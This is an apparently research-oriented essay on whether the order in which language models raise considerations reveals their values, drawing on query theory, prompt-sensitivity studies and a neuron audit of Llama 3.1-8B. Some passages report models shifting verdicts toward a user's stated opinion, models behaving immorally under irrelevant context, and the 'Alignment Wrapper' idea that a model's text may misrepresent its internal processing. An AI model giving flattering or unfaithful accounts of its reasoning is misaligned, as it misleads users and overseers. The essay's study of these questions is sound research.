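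In the same year, Weber, Johnson and colleagues applied the idea to delayed rewards in *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* and broke it into four hypotheses. People split a decision into component questions, such as "Why should I consume now?" and "Why should I wait to get more later?" They answer these one at a time, starting with whatever favours the status quo. Answering the first question makes answers to the second harder to retrieve. Memory researchers call this *output interference* and have seen it in experiments where recalling part of a memorised list makes the rest harder to recall. The first question therefore yields more reasons, and the balance of reasons tips the choice.

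They applied it to the puzzle of why people are less patient when they have to put off a reward than when they can bring one forward. In the first experiment, 176 volunteers took part online. Half expected a $50 Amazon gift certificate that day and could wait three months for a larger one. The other half expected $75 in three months and could take a smaller one that day. The researchers had picked one participant at random beforehand to receive a real certificate. Before choosing, participants typed their thoughts one at a time, averaging 3.6 each. They then made a series of choices in which the amount changed by $5 at a time, which showed where each person switched from one option to the other. Near the end, they marked each of their own thoughts as favouring now, later or neither. These labels correlated at 0.88 with those of blind raters.

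The researchers turned each switching point into a discount factor:

$$\delta = \left(\frac{x_1}{x_2}\right)^{1/(t_2-t_1)}$$

Here $x_1$ is the amount today that a person found as good as $x_2$ in three months. Time is in years, so the exponent is 4. A $\delta$ of 1 means that a person values money later as much as money today, and lower values mean less patience. The average $\delta$ was 0.34 for people who could delay payment and 0.57 for people who could accelerate it. Someone who expected $50 today therefore wanted about $65.50 to wait three months, while someone who expected $75 in three months would accept about $65 today.

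To score the order of thoughts, they used the *standardised median rank difference*:

$$\text{SMRD} = \frac{2\,(MR_p - MR_i)}{n}$$

$MR_p$ is the median rank of the patient thoughts, $MR_i$ is the median rank of the impatient ones, and $n$ is the number of thoughts on the list. If someone types two reasons to take the money now and then two reasons to wait, the median rank is 1.5 for the impatient thoughts and 3.5 for the patient ones, which gives a score of 1. The order now, later, now, later gives 0.5, and now, later, later, now gives 0. The average score was +0.22 in the delay group and −0.18 in the acceleration group, so each group tended to start with reasons for what it already expected to get. The delay group also listed a larger share of impatient thoughts, 39 percent against 28 percent in the acceleration group.

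Weber and colleagues then combined the order score with the share of impatient thoughts, because the two correlated at 0.68. The combined measure correlated at 0.54 with the discount factor, which is high for a measure based on three or four typed thoughts. Including it in the analysis reduced the effect of the offer on patience from 0.34 to 0.26, so the listed thoughts account for about a quarter of that effect. The rest has some other explanation or comes from thoughts the participants didn't type.

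Columbia Business School's *Query Theory and Aspect Listing*, a guide to the method, states the result more strongly: people tend to choose the option for which they first list supportive thoughts. But in their first experiment, Weber and colleagues predicted patience from a combination of the order and number of people's thoughts, so the experiment doesn't show how well the first thought alone predicts patience.

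### Reversing the order

People might also choose first and then type thoughts that justify the choice. To test whether order itself has an effect, Weber and colleagues gave 112 new volunteers the same offers but asked for the two kinds of reasons separately, in an order the researchers set. Half listed reasons for the status quo first, as people in the first experiment had tended to do unprompted. The other half started with reasons for the alternative.

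| Order of thoughts | Delay $\delta$ | Acceleration $\delta$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free (first experiment) | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Status quo first | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Alternative first | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

With the order reversed, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Weber and colleagues tested the gap separately in each group but did not test the difference between the groups. A rough calculation from their figures puts that difference at about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For someone due $100,000 in three months, the change in the delay group from 0.28 to 0.41 would raise the amount they'd accept today from $72,740 to $80,020.

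This result is hard to explain by feelings alone. One popular explanation of the asymmetry is that the pain of giving up a reward today is greater than the pleasure of gaining one today. Weber and colleagues point out that this difference should not shrink just because people list their reasons in a different order. One weakness of the design is that asking first for reasons to wait may hint at what the researchers hope to hear.

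The gap shrank but did not reverse when the order of the reasons was reversed. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may have silently gone through the reasons in their usual order before following the instructions.

A third experiment, with 89 volunteers, looked for interference in memory without asking anyone to list reasons. After choosing, half of them sorted 20 short sentences as fast as they could by whether each was a reason for a decision like theirs. People in the delay group were quicker to recognise reasons for taking the certificate now, and people in the acceleration group were quicker to recognise reasons for waiting. This fits the theory, but the sorting came after the choice, so people may have been quick to recognise reasons for what they had just chosen. The researchers concede that difficulty switching between tasks could also explain the interference.

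Later work has mostly supported the effect of reversing the order of thoughts, though the effect looks smaller than in the early experiments. *Asymmetric discounting of gains and losses* (2011) extended the design to losses, and reversing the order again removed the pattern the theory was meant to explain. *Memory retrieval processes help explain the incumbency advantage* (Spälti, Brandt and Zeelenberg, 2017) studied voting. In the first experiment (256 participants), people tended to think first about the incumbent, whom they also preferred. In the second (427 participants), changing the order of thoughts changed the strength of that preference.

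*A meta analysis of query theory* (2025) gives the best overall estimate. On average, manipulating the order of thoughts reduced the effect of framing on choice by more than half, from 0.92 standard deviations to 0.39.

### Order or number of reasons

According to query theory, order matters because it changes how many reasons of each kind a person finds. If so, someone who already knows how many reasons there are on each side should learn little more from their order.

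In *The reference dependence roots of inaction inertia*, Pogacar, Brigden and colleagues (2023) asked 831 students to imagine buying a $100 amusement-park pass for $90. Some read that they had just missed a $40 price, some that they had missed an $80 price, and the rest were told of no earlier offer. On a scale from 1 to 11, students who had missed the $40 price put their likelihood of buying at 4.95, compared with 6.67 for those told of no earlier offer. The students who had missed the $40 price also tended to raise criticisms of the current offer sooner.

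The order of the thoughts and the balance between positive and negative ones correlated at 0.66, close to the figure for the gift certificates. When Pogacar and colleagues put both into a regression with two other measures, the balance predicted how likely students said they were to buy, but the order did not. The regression is hard to interpret, so this is not strong evidence that order adds nothing. One of the other two measures was available for only 136 students, but the published statistics imply a sample of more than 800.

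The order of thoughts is hard to separate from the number of each kind. The SMRD formula uses the median rank of both kinds, so it has no value for someone who lists only criticisms. Pogacar and colleagues evidently scored one-sided lists anyway, since their analysis of order covers all 831 students. If they gave such lists the most extreme score, which would be a natural choice, the order score partly reflects that one side is missing. Scoring a model's reasons for and against outdoor eggs this way would raise the same problem, because many answers would contain only reasons in favor. It is safer to report the number of reasons alongside their order and check whether order still predicts anything once number is accounted for.

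Query theory also complicates inferring values from order. The two groups in the gift-certificate experiments came from the same pool of volunteers, and they differed in which thoughts came first because they received different offers. Someone who saw only the lists might conclude that the delay group valued immediate pleasure more. In the meta-analysis, framing shifted the order of thoughts by 0.34 standard deviations in a pooled sample of 11,202, a modest shift that leaves room for differences between people. Weber and colleagues found that people with more prominent impatient thoughts discounted more steeply across both groups, so the lists did contain some information about the people who wrote them.

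### Attitudes that come to mind quickly

Research on *attitude accessibility* more directly supports the idea that how readily something comes to mind is a sign of its importance. The psychologist Russell Fazio treats an attitude as a link in memory between a thing and an evaluation of it, and measures the link's strength by how fast a person answers a question about the thing. Fazio and Williams (1986) timed voters' answers about the candidates in the 1984 US presidential election. Those who answered quickly later voted more in line with their stated attitudes.

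In a 1989 experiment, Fazio, Powell and Williams let people choose among products arranged in two rows. People's choices matched their attitudes more closely when those attitudes came to mind quickly. When the attitudes came to mind slowly, a product's place in the front row had more influence on the choice. On this evidence, a consideration that comes to mind readily is more likely to guide what a person does and less easily displaced by how the options are arranged.

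But an attitude can become accessible for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Powell and Fazio showed in 1984 that expressing an attitude repeatedly makes it come to mind faster. Language models learn from text that repeats itself a great deal, so advice that appears in thousands of articles on school lunches could come up first for a similar reason. Miller and Peterson's distinction between accessibility and importance therefore matters for models as well as people.

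Fazio measures speed, which has no direct equivalent in a model because a model does about as much computation for an easy word as for a hard one. The closest counterpart is probably how likely a model is to raise a consideration next, which researchers can estimate from many answers to the same question.

### Emphasis in politics and surveys

Political scientists also infer priorities from emphasis. According to *saliency theory*, parties compete more by drawing attention to issues that favour them than by changing their positions. The Manifesto Project, which codes party programmes sentence by sentence, therefore measures a party's priorities by the share of sentences that mention each issue. The order of the issues doesn't affect this measure. Benoit and Laver, in *Measuring issue salience for political parties using LLMs*, note that a text may also show priority through its structure,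 including where an issue appears and whether it has its own heading. One strongly worded sentence may also indicate higher priority than a dozen mild ones.

Benoit and Laver had language models judge the priorities in manifestos from 21 countries and compared the results with expert ratings. The match was worse than for parties' positions, where a similar method had produced correlations of around 0.90 on five issues. They question whether manifestos are the best source on what parties really care about, since manifestos are strategic documents. As a control, they added defence against asteroids, which they expected no manifesto to mention even though governments spend substantial sums on it. An issue's absence from a manifesto is therefore poor evidence that the issue doesn't matter.

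Developers train their models to be useful to customers and to follow company policies, so an allergy warning at the top of a lunch plan may reflect a rule about safety warnings. The warning's position alone would not show that this rule is one of the model's values, but someone could reasonably call it one if the model also gave allergies priority when choosing ingredients.

Survey researchers have had a similar argument about open questions, in which people name an issue in their own words. Critics suspected that the answers captured superficial concerns. Geer tested this in an experiment and concluded in 1991 that open questions do measure issues that matter to the people who answer. His result concerns which issues people mention, not how early they mention them, but it supports taking unprompted mentions seriously.

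Wlezien (2005) raised a different objection to one of the most common open questions, which asks people to name the most important problem facing the country. For an issue to be a problem, it has to matter and also be going badly. Someone who cares most about the economy may name crime because the economy is doing well. Mentions of crime can therefore rise because crime has got worse, with no change in how much people care about it. Johns (2010) questioned how to interpret the similar "most important issue" question in British election surveys.

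The order of considerations in a lunch plan likewise reflects both how important each one is and how urgent it is at the moment. Suppose the parent adds that the younger child came home with a rash after eating a friend's sandwich. The model would probably, and rightly, put allergies first in its next plan, but it would be odd to say that it now valued avoiding allergic reactions more than it did an hour ago. To use order to compare how much a model values different considerations, a researcher would have to hold the urgency of each one steady or deliberately vary it across many questions.

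### From people to models

The best reason to expect early considerations to matter in a language model is that each word it generates depends on the words before it. This influence is part of how models generate text, whereas the influence of people's early thoughts on their later ones is a hypothesis about memory.

*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) used this. The researchers asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to choose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one and to explain its reasoning. It typically listed reasons, such as uncertainty and opportunity cost, before it chose. They then asked it again to choose, with its reasons still in the conversation. The procedure is close to thought listing, and someone could apply the SMRD formula to such lists without changing it.

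Later words depend on earlier ones, but the influence could be strong or weak, and it could go either way. Output interference predicts that early reasons for one side will make reasons for the other less likely to appear. But a model that opens with three reasons to wait might be more likely to write "on the other hand", because so much written advice follows that pattern. Finding out which happens would require changing the early text and recording what the model then chooses.

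A more basic objection is that a model's first words may not be its first thoughts. The volunteers in the gift-certificate experiment typed thoughts as they occurred, after practising on another topic. A lunch plan is closer to a letter of advice, which people also rearrange for the reader's benefit. The model processes the whole question before it writes its first word, so it may have connected lunches with hens by then and still place the hens in the last paragraph. If it writes a reasoning trace first, it may reorder the considerations from the trace when it writes the answer. The trace is closer to a list of thoughts, though training shapes traces too.

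Forgetting also works differently in people and models. In query theory, a person who has just listed three reasons to take the money now has trouble retrieving reasons to wait. A model can use everything it has learned, along with the full text so far, at every step, and nothing in that process obviously corresponds to the inhibition of competing memories. Late considerations may still get less space in a model's answer, but that is because the answer is nearly finished rather than because the model has trouble retrieving them, and a longer answer could include them.

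It is also unclear whether models choose in the way query theory was built to explain. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested choices between sooner and later rewards and found that one model, Qwen3-8B, needed larger premiums for longer delays, as people do, but hardly discounted rewards over short periods. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) concludes that language models lack the stable and coherent preferences over time that people show. Neither result shows how the order of a model's reasons relates to its choices.

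The human correlations also come from comparing different people. In the gift-certificate study, a different person wrote each list, so the correlation of 0.54 partly reflects lasting differences between impatient and patient people. A hundred lunch plans from one model differ because the software draws words at random. If the plans that mention hens early also contain less ham, this would show that the early and late parts of an answer are correlated. To find out whether what a model mentions first reflects a stable value, a researcher would need to compare many models, or one model across many situations, and check whether earlier mentions of animal welfare are associated with different choices.

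### What order does to readers

The order in which a model raises considerations could matter to users even if it revealed nothing about the model's values. Whiteley, a philosopher, argues that anyone who communicates has to say one thing before another, and that whatever comes first tends to attract more attention. A text that discusses differences between men and women before the similarities may activate beliefs about gender differences that its readers already hold, whereas the choice between calling a scarf "orange and blue" and "blue and orange" seems trivial. If those beliefs are false or unfair, the order does harm, even if the writer chose it without thinking. Whiteley also suggests that putting the differences first may be a subtle form of bias, and that order is insidiously powerful because it looks so unimportant. The effect on readers is the same whether a model values what it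 mentions first, follows a template, or happened to sample one word instead of another.

Putting something first may not change what people do. In the Food Standards Agency's *Testing ordering interventions*, shoppers in an online supermarket saw products either in random order or sorted by sustainability. They picked a more sustainable product 59.5 percent of the time when the order was random, 58.8 percent when products were sorted without explanation, and 59.6 percent when a message explained the order. This trial of product listings doesn't refute Whiteley's argument, which is about attention to language. But shoppers may pay attention to what comes first and still buy what they usually buy, and a parent could read about the hens in the opening line and still buy the same eggs.

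## The case that order follows the question and the format

If a parent asks for a week of *cheap* school lunches, the word "cheap" will probably move cost to the top of the answer. Mentioning a child's rash would likewise move allergies up. On the second view of order of mention, most of the order in a model's answers can be explained this way.

Genre can also determine the order. Advice about a medicine usually starts with who should not take it, and a product review often leaves the price until the end, whatever the writer thinks about money. Training can determine the order too, because developers adjust a model using example answers and people's ratings of its answers. If raters preferred answers about food that opened with a line on balanced diets, the model would learn to open that way, even when someone asks what to serve at a birthday party.

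The most important consideration can also come last. A judge goes through the facts and the arguments before giving the ruling, and plenty of advice builds up to its main point. Suppose a lunch plan covers nutrition, cost, variety and preparation time, then ends, "Above all, check every label for nuts." Most readers would take allergies to be the priority, but allergies get a mean reciprocal rank of 0.20 and nutrition gets 1. A coder could record phrases like "above all" separately, but would still miss answers that build up to their main point without such a phrase.

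### What the question gives away

Even irrelevant words in a question can affect the answer. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, found this in all 13 models they tested and called it *semantic leakage*. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may say he drives a school bus.

*Guilt by Association* (2026) found, across 246 sets of prompts, that an irrelevant fact about one person leaks into what a model writes about another. In one version, Henry likes koalas and the model completes a sentence about Henry's favourite food. Leakage there might be a weak inference, since a person's tastes are some evidence about the rest of his life. In another version, Henry still likes koalas but the sentence is about Michael's favourite food, and the leakage persists. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Smilga which found that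 larger models leak more, so better models may not solve the problem.

A mention can depend heavily on the prompt and still count as unprompted. For example, if the parent mentions that the younger child looks after the class hamster, the model might be more likely to write a line about hens.

Moral test cases usually give away much more. *Discerning What Matters* describes how their writers include only the details that matter, use loaded words such as "steal", and present the case as a dilemma. Readers also assume that whatever a story mentions is relevant. In one published case, a policeman called Thanh could start a graffiti-removal project that would cover murals with artistic value, so a model that brings up artistic value is only repeating the question.

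Kilov, Hendy and their co-authors ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. In the first, six models and a group of people answered 12 published cases, and 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs. The assessors judged four of the models significantly better than the people at identifying the morally important features, and none worse. In the second experiment, which used 12 new scenarios with plainer language and irrelevant details, three of the six models did significantly worse than the people and none did better. On the fitted scale, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's win rate against the human answers fell from about 53 percent to about 41 percent.

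The new scenarios differed from the old ones in several ways, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of cues in the question. For instance, the models may have seen the published cases in training. The researchers also picked the best human answer to each case, and all six models date from early 2025 or before. In both experiments, the researchers asked outright for the relevant features, so they tested whether those features were mentioned on request, not the order in which they came up.

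A small change of wording can even decide whether there is an order to score. In an informal test in May 2026, a plain question about which jobs are morally best usually produced hedging and no concrete advice. With an extra sentence that conceded disagreement and told the model to pick anyway, all ten configurations tested (of seven leading models) named specific jobs. The same ten also said where they would give money away. The person who ran the test recorded the position of each cause, using order of mention wherever an answer didn't rank its causes explicitly:

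| Cause | Giving money | Choosing a job |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | in 10 of 10 answers, first in 8 | in 5 of 10, first in 1 |
| Catastrophic AI risk | in 6 of 10, never first | in 8 of 10, first or tied for first in 4 |
| Animal welfare | in 3 of 10, always second | in 1 of 10, fourth |

The answers about money suggest that these models put global health first, while the answers about jobs suggest they put AI risk first. Both orders could come from online advice, which may recommend different causes to donors and job seekers. The table has only one scored answer per configuration and question, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. Later tries showed that the charity answers also depended on phrasing. Asking what the model would *do* with the money, rather than where it would *give* it, seemed to make the answers more conventional.

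### Irrelevant material around the question

If order followed every accident of wording, one would expect noise in the prompt to change the considerations themselves. The results of the largest test of this are fairly reassuring. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases covering five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, in settings from family life to public institutions. They then added three types of noise: a short emotional or neutral story before the case, irrelevant details within it, or an unrelated conversation from a real user's chat history.

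Eight models listed every morally relevant feature they could find in each version, three times. The noise significantly changed the number of features in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise condition. To compare meanings, the researchers pooled the three lists and used a separate program to convert them into vectors, which point in similar directions when texts have similar meanings. Similarity was the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Average similarity between the lists for the clean and noisy versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86 across models. Answers to unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69.

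The models therefore raised much the same considerations each time but divided them into more or fewer items. That alone can change a score such as Smith's S, which depends on list length.

However, scoring higher than unrelated cases is a weak test. A stricter one would compare the score with the similarity between two batches of answers to the same clean case. The measure can detect failures, since a much smaller model did fall to the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise. But it matches each feature with its closest counterpart anywhere in the other list, so it would give a perfect score to the same list in reverse order. MORPH-1K is therefore evidence that the *set* of considerations is fairly stable, but it does not test their order.

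The emotional stories came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which found that irrelevant context led models to behave immorally in several cases. The two results are compatible, since a model can list the same features and still reach a different verdict.

### The order of the input

The clearest evidence that order follows the prompt comes from finance. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (2026) gave models records for several versions of a financial product and asked questions that didn't specify which version the user meant. Many answers reported figures for two versions, and nothing in the question or the records gave a reason to put either first. In 130 of 145 such answers, the version in the first column of the records came first. Swapping the columns changed which version came first in 61 of 84 matched pairs.

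Unlike most of the evidence so far, this is a controlled test of order in the answers themselves. The plan that came first usually reflected the layout of a table rather than the model's preference. The other 23 pairs kept the same leading plan after the swap, perhaps because the model preferred it or by chance.

Layout has much less influence when the content gives a reason to prefer one item. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) analysed 14,395 trials in which models ranked products. Ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4 percent of the variation in rank, while position in the product list explained 6.5 percent and brand 1.2 percent. Brand mattered most for mid-quality products, where it served as a tiebreaker.

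Researchers who look for unprompted values tend to ask open questions, which give the model little reason to put one consideration before another. A tiebreaker such as layout is likely to have the most effect on answers to these questions. If the parent writes "My kids like pasta, and we're on a budget," the answer may discuss pasta before money only because the parent mentioned them in that order.

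To score the order of brands in model answers, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) recommends asking the same question in many separate sessions, then reporting how often a brand appears and its mean reciprocal rank. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have combined such scoring with a swap test for moral considerations that a model raises unprompted. Nair and Wang scored the order of values, but they told the models to put preferred values at the top.

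For moral questions, the available tests change the order of the input and record the verdict. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models. The user gave one reason for an action and one against it, then asked what to do. Reversing the two reasons switched the recommendation in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model. (In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), reversing the options changed the ranking of moral principles in 26 of 30 sets.)

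The recommendation tended to move towards whichever reason came second, but the effect was significant only when the two reasons arrived in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues ran each conversation with a single random seed, so some switches may be ordinary variation between runs, though that wouldn't favour the later reason. These results concern verdicts, but they count against assuming that later considerations matter less to a model.

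Three of the four models also shifted their recommendations towards a view that the user had stated at the start, by 2 to 6.5 percent of the scale on average. Language that justified the user's view was most common in the reply right after the user stated it, so scoring the considerations in that reply would partly measure the user's opinion. Talk about the weather made no difference to the verdicts.

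### Changing the format or the language

Rewording a question may be too weak a test, because format seems to matter more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of presenting everyday dilemmas. Surface edits had a limited effect on whom the models blamed. Changing the story's point of view, changing whether the verdict came before or after the explanation, and requiring a structured answer had larger effects.

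Priorities among values also change with the format. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) measured ten values in ten models, first with a standard questionnaire, in which respondents rate how much they resemble, for example, a person who cares about equality. It then tested the models in concrete situations where values conflict, and found that their priorities shifted broadly. A model can approve of every value on a questionnaire, so we should expect some change when it has to choose. Still, a ranking from one format is poor evidence about the ranking in another.

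Farid, Lin and colleagues come closer to measuring order of mention in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025). They had models reason step by step about moral cases in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For one model, Qwen-3.5-27B, they treated each sentence of its reasoning as a step and scored the words with a dictionary that estimates how strongly each word signals care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity.

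In English and Chinese, moral vocabulary stayed fairly strong through most of the reasoning. In Arabic, Spanish and especially Russian, it dropped sharply in the later steps, and in Hindi it was weak throughout. In most languages it also changed abruptly in the final sentence. The same model can therefore place its moral vocabulary differently depending on the language, and final sentences seem to follow their own conventions.

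The researchers translated the dictionary from English, so it may miss moral words in other languages. A high count of moral words may also reflect a model's familiarity with moral vocabulary rather than its stance on the question, a confusion Brazilek and Dunn warn about in tests based on word probabilities. Nor does the count distinguish care for a patient from care for a child or a hen.

The broad structure of the reasoning varied less. A second model labelled each explanation with up to 15 phases, such as identifying the problem or analysing who is affected. Its labels agreed reasonably well with an expert's on 40 samples (kappa of 0.73 in English and 0.68 in Hindi). Identifying the problem and applying an ethical framework were the most common phases, with only small differences between languages. This structure could be a genre that models learned from written ethics, a stable property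 of the model that survives translation, or both.

### Habits from training

Training can make a consideration common in answers simply because it is common in text. In *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025), models took a standard test of verbal fluency in which they produced words that fit a spelling rule. For many of the models, how often they produced a word depended reliably on how common it is in ordinary language. Considerations are more complicated than single words, but the result fits the earlier suggestion that stock advice about school lunches comes up first because it is common.

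Models don't seem to copy stock passages word for word. Farid and colleagues traced more than 26,000 English answers by OLMo-2-32B, a model whose training data is public, and found that only about 3 percent of the generated text matched the training data verbatim. The matches were mostly in the middle of the reasoning. But a model can learn a standard order without copying any sentences, just as a student can learn to write a five-paragraph essay.

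Developers can also change the reasons a model gives while keeping its advice the same. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes training data built for this purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered questions that involve animals, then rewrote the answers so that concern for the animals fitted naturally into the advice. In a further version, practical reasons such as cost, safety or durability replaced the moral ones. All the versions recommended the same action. Applied to the lunch plan, this procedure would keep the outdoor eggs but replace the hens' suffering with, say, the children's health. A coder would then score animal welfare in only one of the two plans, even though the parent would buy the same eggs under both.

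### Why a trained habit still counts

People who treat order of mention as evidence of a model's values can accept nearly all of this. Suppose a model raises animal welfare near the top of answers about food, and still does so after paraphrase, resampling, translation and a change from prose to bullet points. The wording can't explain a pattern that persists when the wording changes. Training may well have produced the pattern, as it produced everything else about the model, but the pattern is still a fact about the model. Similarly, asking about allergies before writing any prescription is a fact about how a doctor practises, even though she probably learned to do it at medical school.

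Some evidence suggests that tendencies can be this stable, though it concerns choices rather than order. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested leading models on 50 clinical dilemmas. The models often acknowledged values on both sides but repeatedly made the same decision, even in cases that sharply divided physicians.

Differences between models can also persist when the context changes. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models whether to break a moral rule, then changed the circumstances, for example by turning anonymous hostages into "your family". Most of the changes made models, on average, 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. But the models that broke rules more often in the original cases tended to do so in the new ones too, by about the same margin. A similar result for order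 of mention would show that the order depends on both the question and the model.

The argument establishes less than its defenders may want, because a stable tendency to mention a consideration early is not yet a value. The model may still give that consideration little weight. In Farid and colleagues' data, the models' reasoning had a similar structure across languages, but the accuracy of their verdicts varied widely. On cases that native speakers of each language had judged, the models' accuracy score was 0.75 in English and 0.32 in Hindi.

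A rigid template would also produce stability. Kilov and colleagues concede that a model giving the same generic list for every case would pass their test perfectly. To distinguish a template from something more like concern for animals, a researcher has to show that the mentions change when the reasons for them change.

### Controls for wording, format and length

These points suggest a set of variations on the lunch question:

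| Variation | Example | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "What should I pack for my two kids this week?" | Dependence on exact wording |
| Suggestive word | Ask for "cheap" lunches | How far one word moves a consideration |
| Irrelevant detail | Mention that rain is forecast | Sensitivity to noise |
| Format | Ask for a letter, a table, or the menu before the reasons | Dependence on genre |
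| Language | Ask in Spanish | Whether the pattern survives translation |
| Relevant change | Ask for vegan lunches | Whether mentions respond to reasons |

Each version needs many answers because of the sampling error described earlier. Sauter and Schirmer's design is a good model, with three forms of each question, two orders of the options and ten repetitions, for a total of 60 answers per scenario. When a prompt has to list several things, the simplest safeguard is to shuffle them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) did this in a task where models ranked the requests of shareholders, employees, customers and others, with a new random order for every sample.

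The study also needs a baseline for what the question suggests by itself. Coders can read the question before they see any answers and list the considerations it mentions or implies. For "cheap lunches for my son, who is allergic to nuts", they would list cost and allergies, and the study would report those separately from the rest. A matched prompt without the suggestive words gives a second check. *Guilt by Association* used such prompts, which left out the irrelevant fact included in its other prompts and kept only the sentence for the model to complete.

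Other models provide a third baseline, because they can answer the very same question. Let $s_m$ be a model's score for a consideration on that question, such as its mean reciprocal rank, and let $M$ be the number of models. The excess over the others is

$$\text{excess}_m = s_m - \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k \neq m} s_k$$

If one model scores 0.40 for animal welfare and four others average 0.10, its excess is 0.30. Subtracting the average removes any effect that the question has on all the models equally. It also removes any tendency they all share, perhaps because they learned from similar text, so a low excess doesn't show that a model lacks the tendency. Answers from people writing in the same format would help identify these shared tendencies.

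Length needs a separate control because longer answers have room for more considerations. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared lists of animals by three models with lists by 82 people. To control for length, it drew a target length for each model list at random from the lengths of the human lists. Someone comparing a terse model with a talkative one could match the lengths of their answers in the same way.

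A shuffle test then separates early mention from mere mention. The researcher keeps the considerations in each answer but puts them in random order, many times, and recalculates the score. In a list of $L$ considerations, a randomly placed one has an average reciprocal rank of

$$\frac{1}{L}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

which is 0.46 for five considerations and 0.29 for ten. In the ten lunch answers used to compare scoring formulas, cost came third every time, for a mean reciprocal rank of 0.33. That is *below* what random order would give, so cost owed its score entirely to appearing in every answer. Animal welfare came first in all four answers that mentioned it. The chance of that happening in random order is $(1/5)^4$, or about 1 in 600, so its early position calls for an explanation, which might still be the wording of the question.

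A study of brand recommendations shows why this check is useful. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) reports that the average asymmetry between brands was no larger than their inclusion rates and the list lengths alone would produce. It concludes that a brand is either in the set of recommendations or outside it, with "no position to climb". The same may be true of considerations in some kinds of answer, in which case only the mention rate would be worth reporting.

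With several models, questions and formats, a researcher can estimate how much each contributes. A simple version writes the score for a consideration as

$$s_{mqf} = \mu + a_m + b_q + c_f + d_{mq} + e_{mqf}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_m$ is the model's contribution, $b_q$ the question's and $c_f$ the format's. The term $d_{mq}$ covers combinations, such as a model that raises animals early in answers about lunch but not in answers about clothes, and $e_{mqf}$ is what remains. If order only follows the question and the format, $a_m$ should be close to zero for every model. A stable tendency would show up as a clear difference in $a_m$, while a large $d_{mq}$ would point to a habit that belongs to one topic.

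The vegan version of the question is the best check for whether a model is following a template. Most of the variations should leave the considerations roughly unchanged, but this one removes the eggs and ham, which were the main reason to discuss farm animals, so hens should come up less often. If a model still advises the parent to choose free-range eggs, it is repeating a standard line about food.

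## Ranking a model's internal activity

Anyone who suspects that much of a model's text is stock phrases will want other evidence of its priorities. On the third view of order of mention, an answer is a performance for the user, and researchers should look for the model's priorities in its activations. Training rewards good text regardless of how the network produces it, so a model could learn to open with ethics, or to leave it out, whatever else it computes.

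A small comparison of two commercial models shows why text alone can't settle the matter. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro to list every concept they associated with a moral prompt before answering it. For the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, Claude's list started with ethical theories, and Gemini's with railways, momentum and mechanical switches. Across 23 prompts, a single coder classed about 65 percent of Claude's sentences as ethical, compared with about 28 percent of Gemini's.

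The lists are compatible with three explanations. The two models may process the prompts differently, or they may differ only in how accurately they report what they do. The third explanation, which Dasdan and colleagues call the "Alignment Wrapper", is that both networks respond to the railway first and training taught Claude to put the ethics on top.

A weakness of this view is that training improves a model's text by changing the network that writes it, so it changes the activations too. No part of the network holds sincere priorities that training left untouched. Activations could still be better evidence than text, but someone has to show that they are.

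### An audit of 54 moral prompts

Dasdan and colleagues examined Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta whose internal workings anyone can inspect. They used Transluce, a platform that describes individual *neurons*, the units inside a network. For each neuron, the platform collects the texts that activate it most strongly, has a language model propose descriptions, and keeps the one that scores best.

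The 54 prompts came in four groups. Seventeen were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself. Six were long role-playing scenarios, such as a surgeon who must decide whether to implant false memories in a dying child. The other 31 were versions of the trolley problem. Fifteen of these varied the mechanism, such as a lever, a bribe or a military order, and sixteen kept the lever and varied who was on the tracks.

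For each prompt, Transluce listed between 21,000 and 50,000 neurons, strongest first. The researchers labelled a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained any of about forty words, including "moral", "fair", "harm" and "duty". They then had Gemini look for false matches and removed the label from 88 neurons.

Some of the exclusions greatly affect how high ethics appears to rank. One neuron's description mentions tokens for "specific entities, values, or concepts", so it would have been counted as ethics-related because of the word "values". It was among the five strongest unlabelled neurons in about 12 of the 16 trolley prompts that varied the people, so including it would have made ethics appear to rank higher.

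The opposite mistake, missing a moral description, is harder to catch because nobody checked the unmatched descriptions for moral ones. The word list includes "safety" but not "cruelty" or "suffering", so on the school-lunch question the rule could count a neuron for food safety as ethical and miss one for cruelty to hens.

### Scores for neurons and clusters

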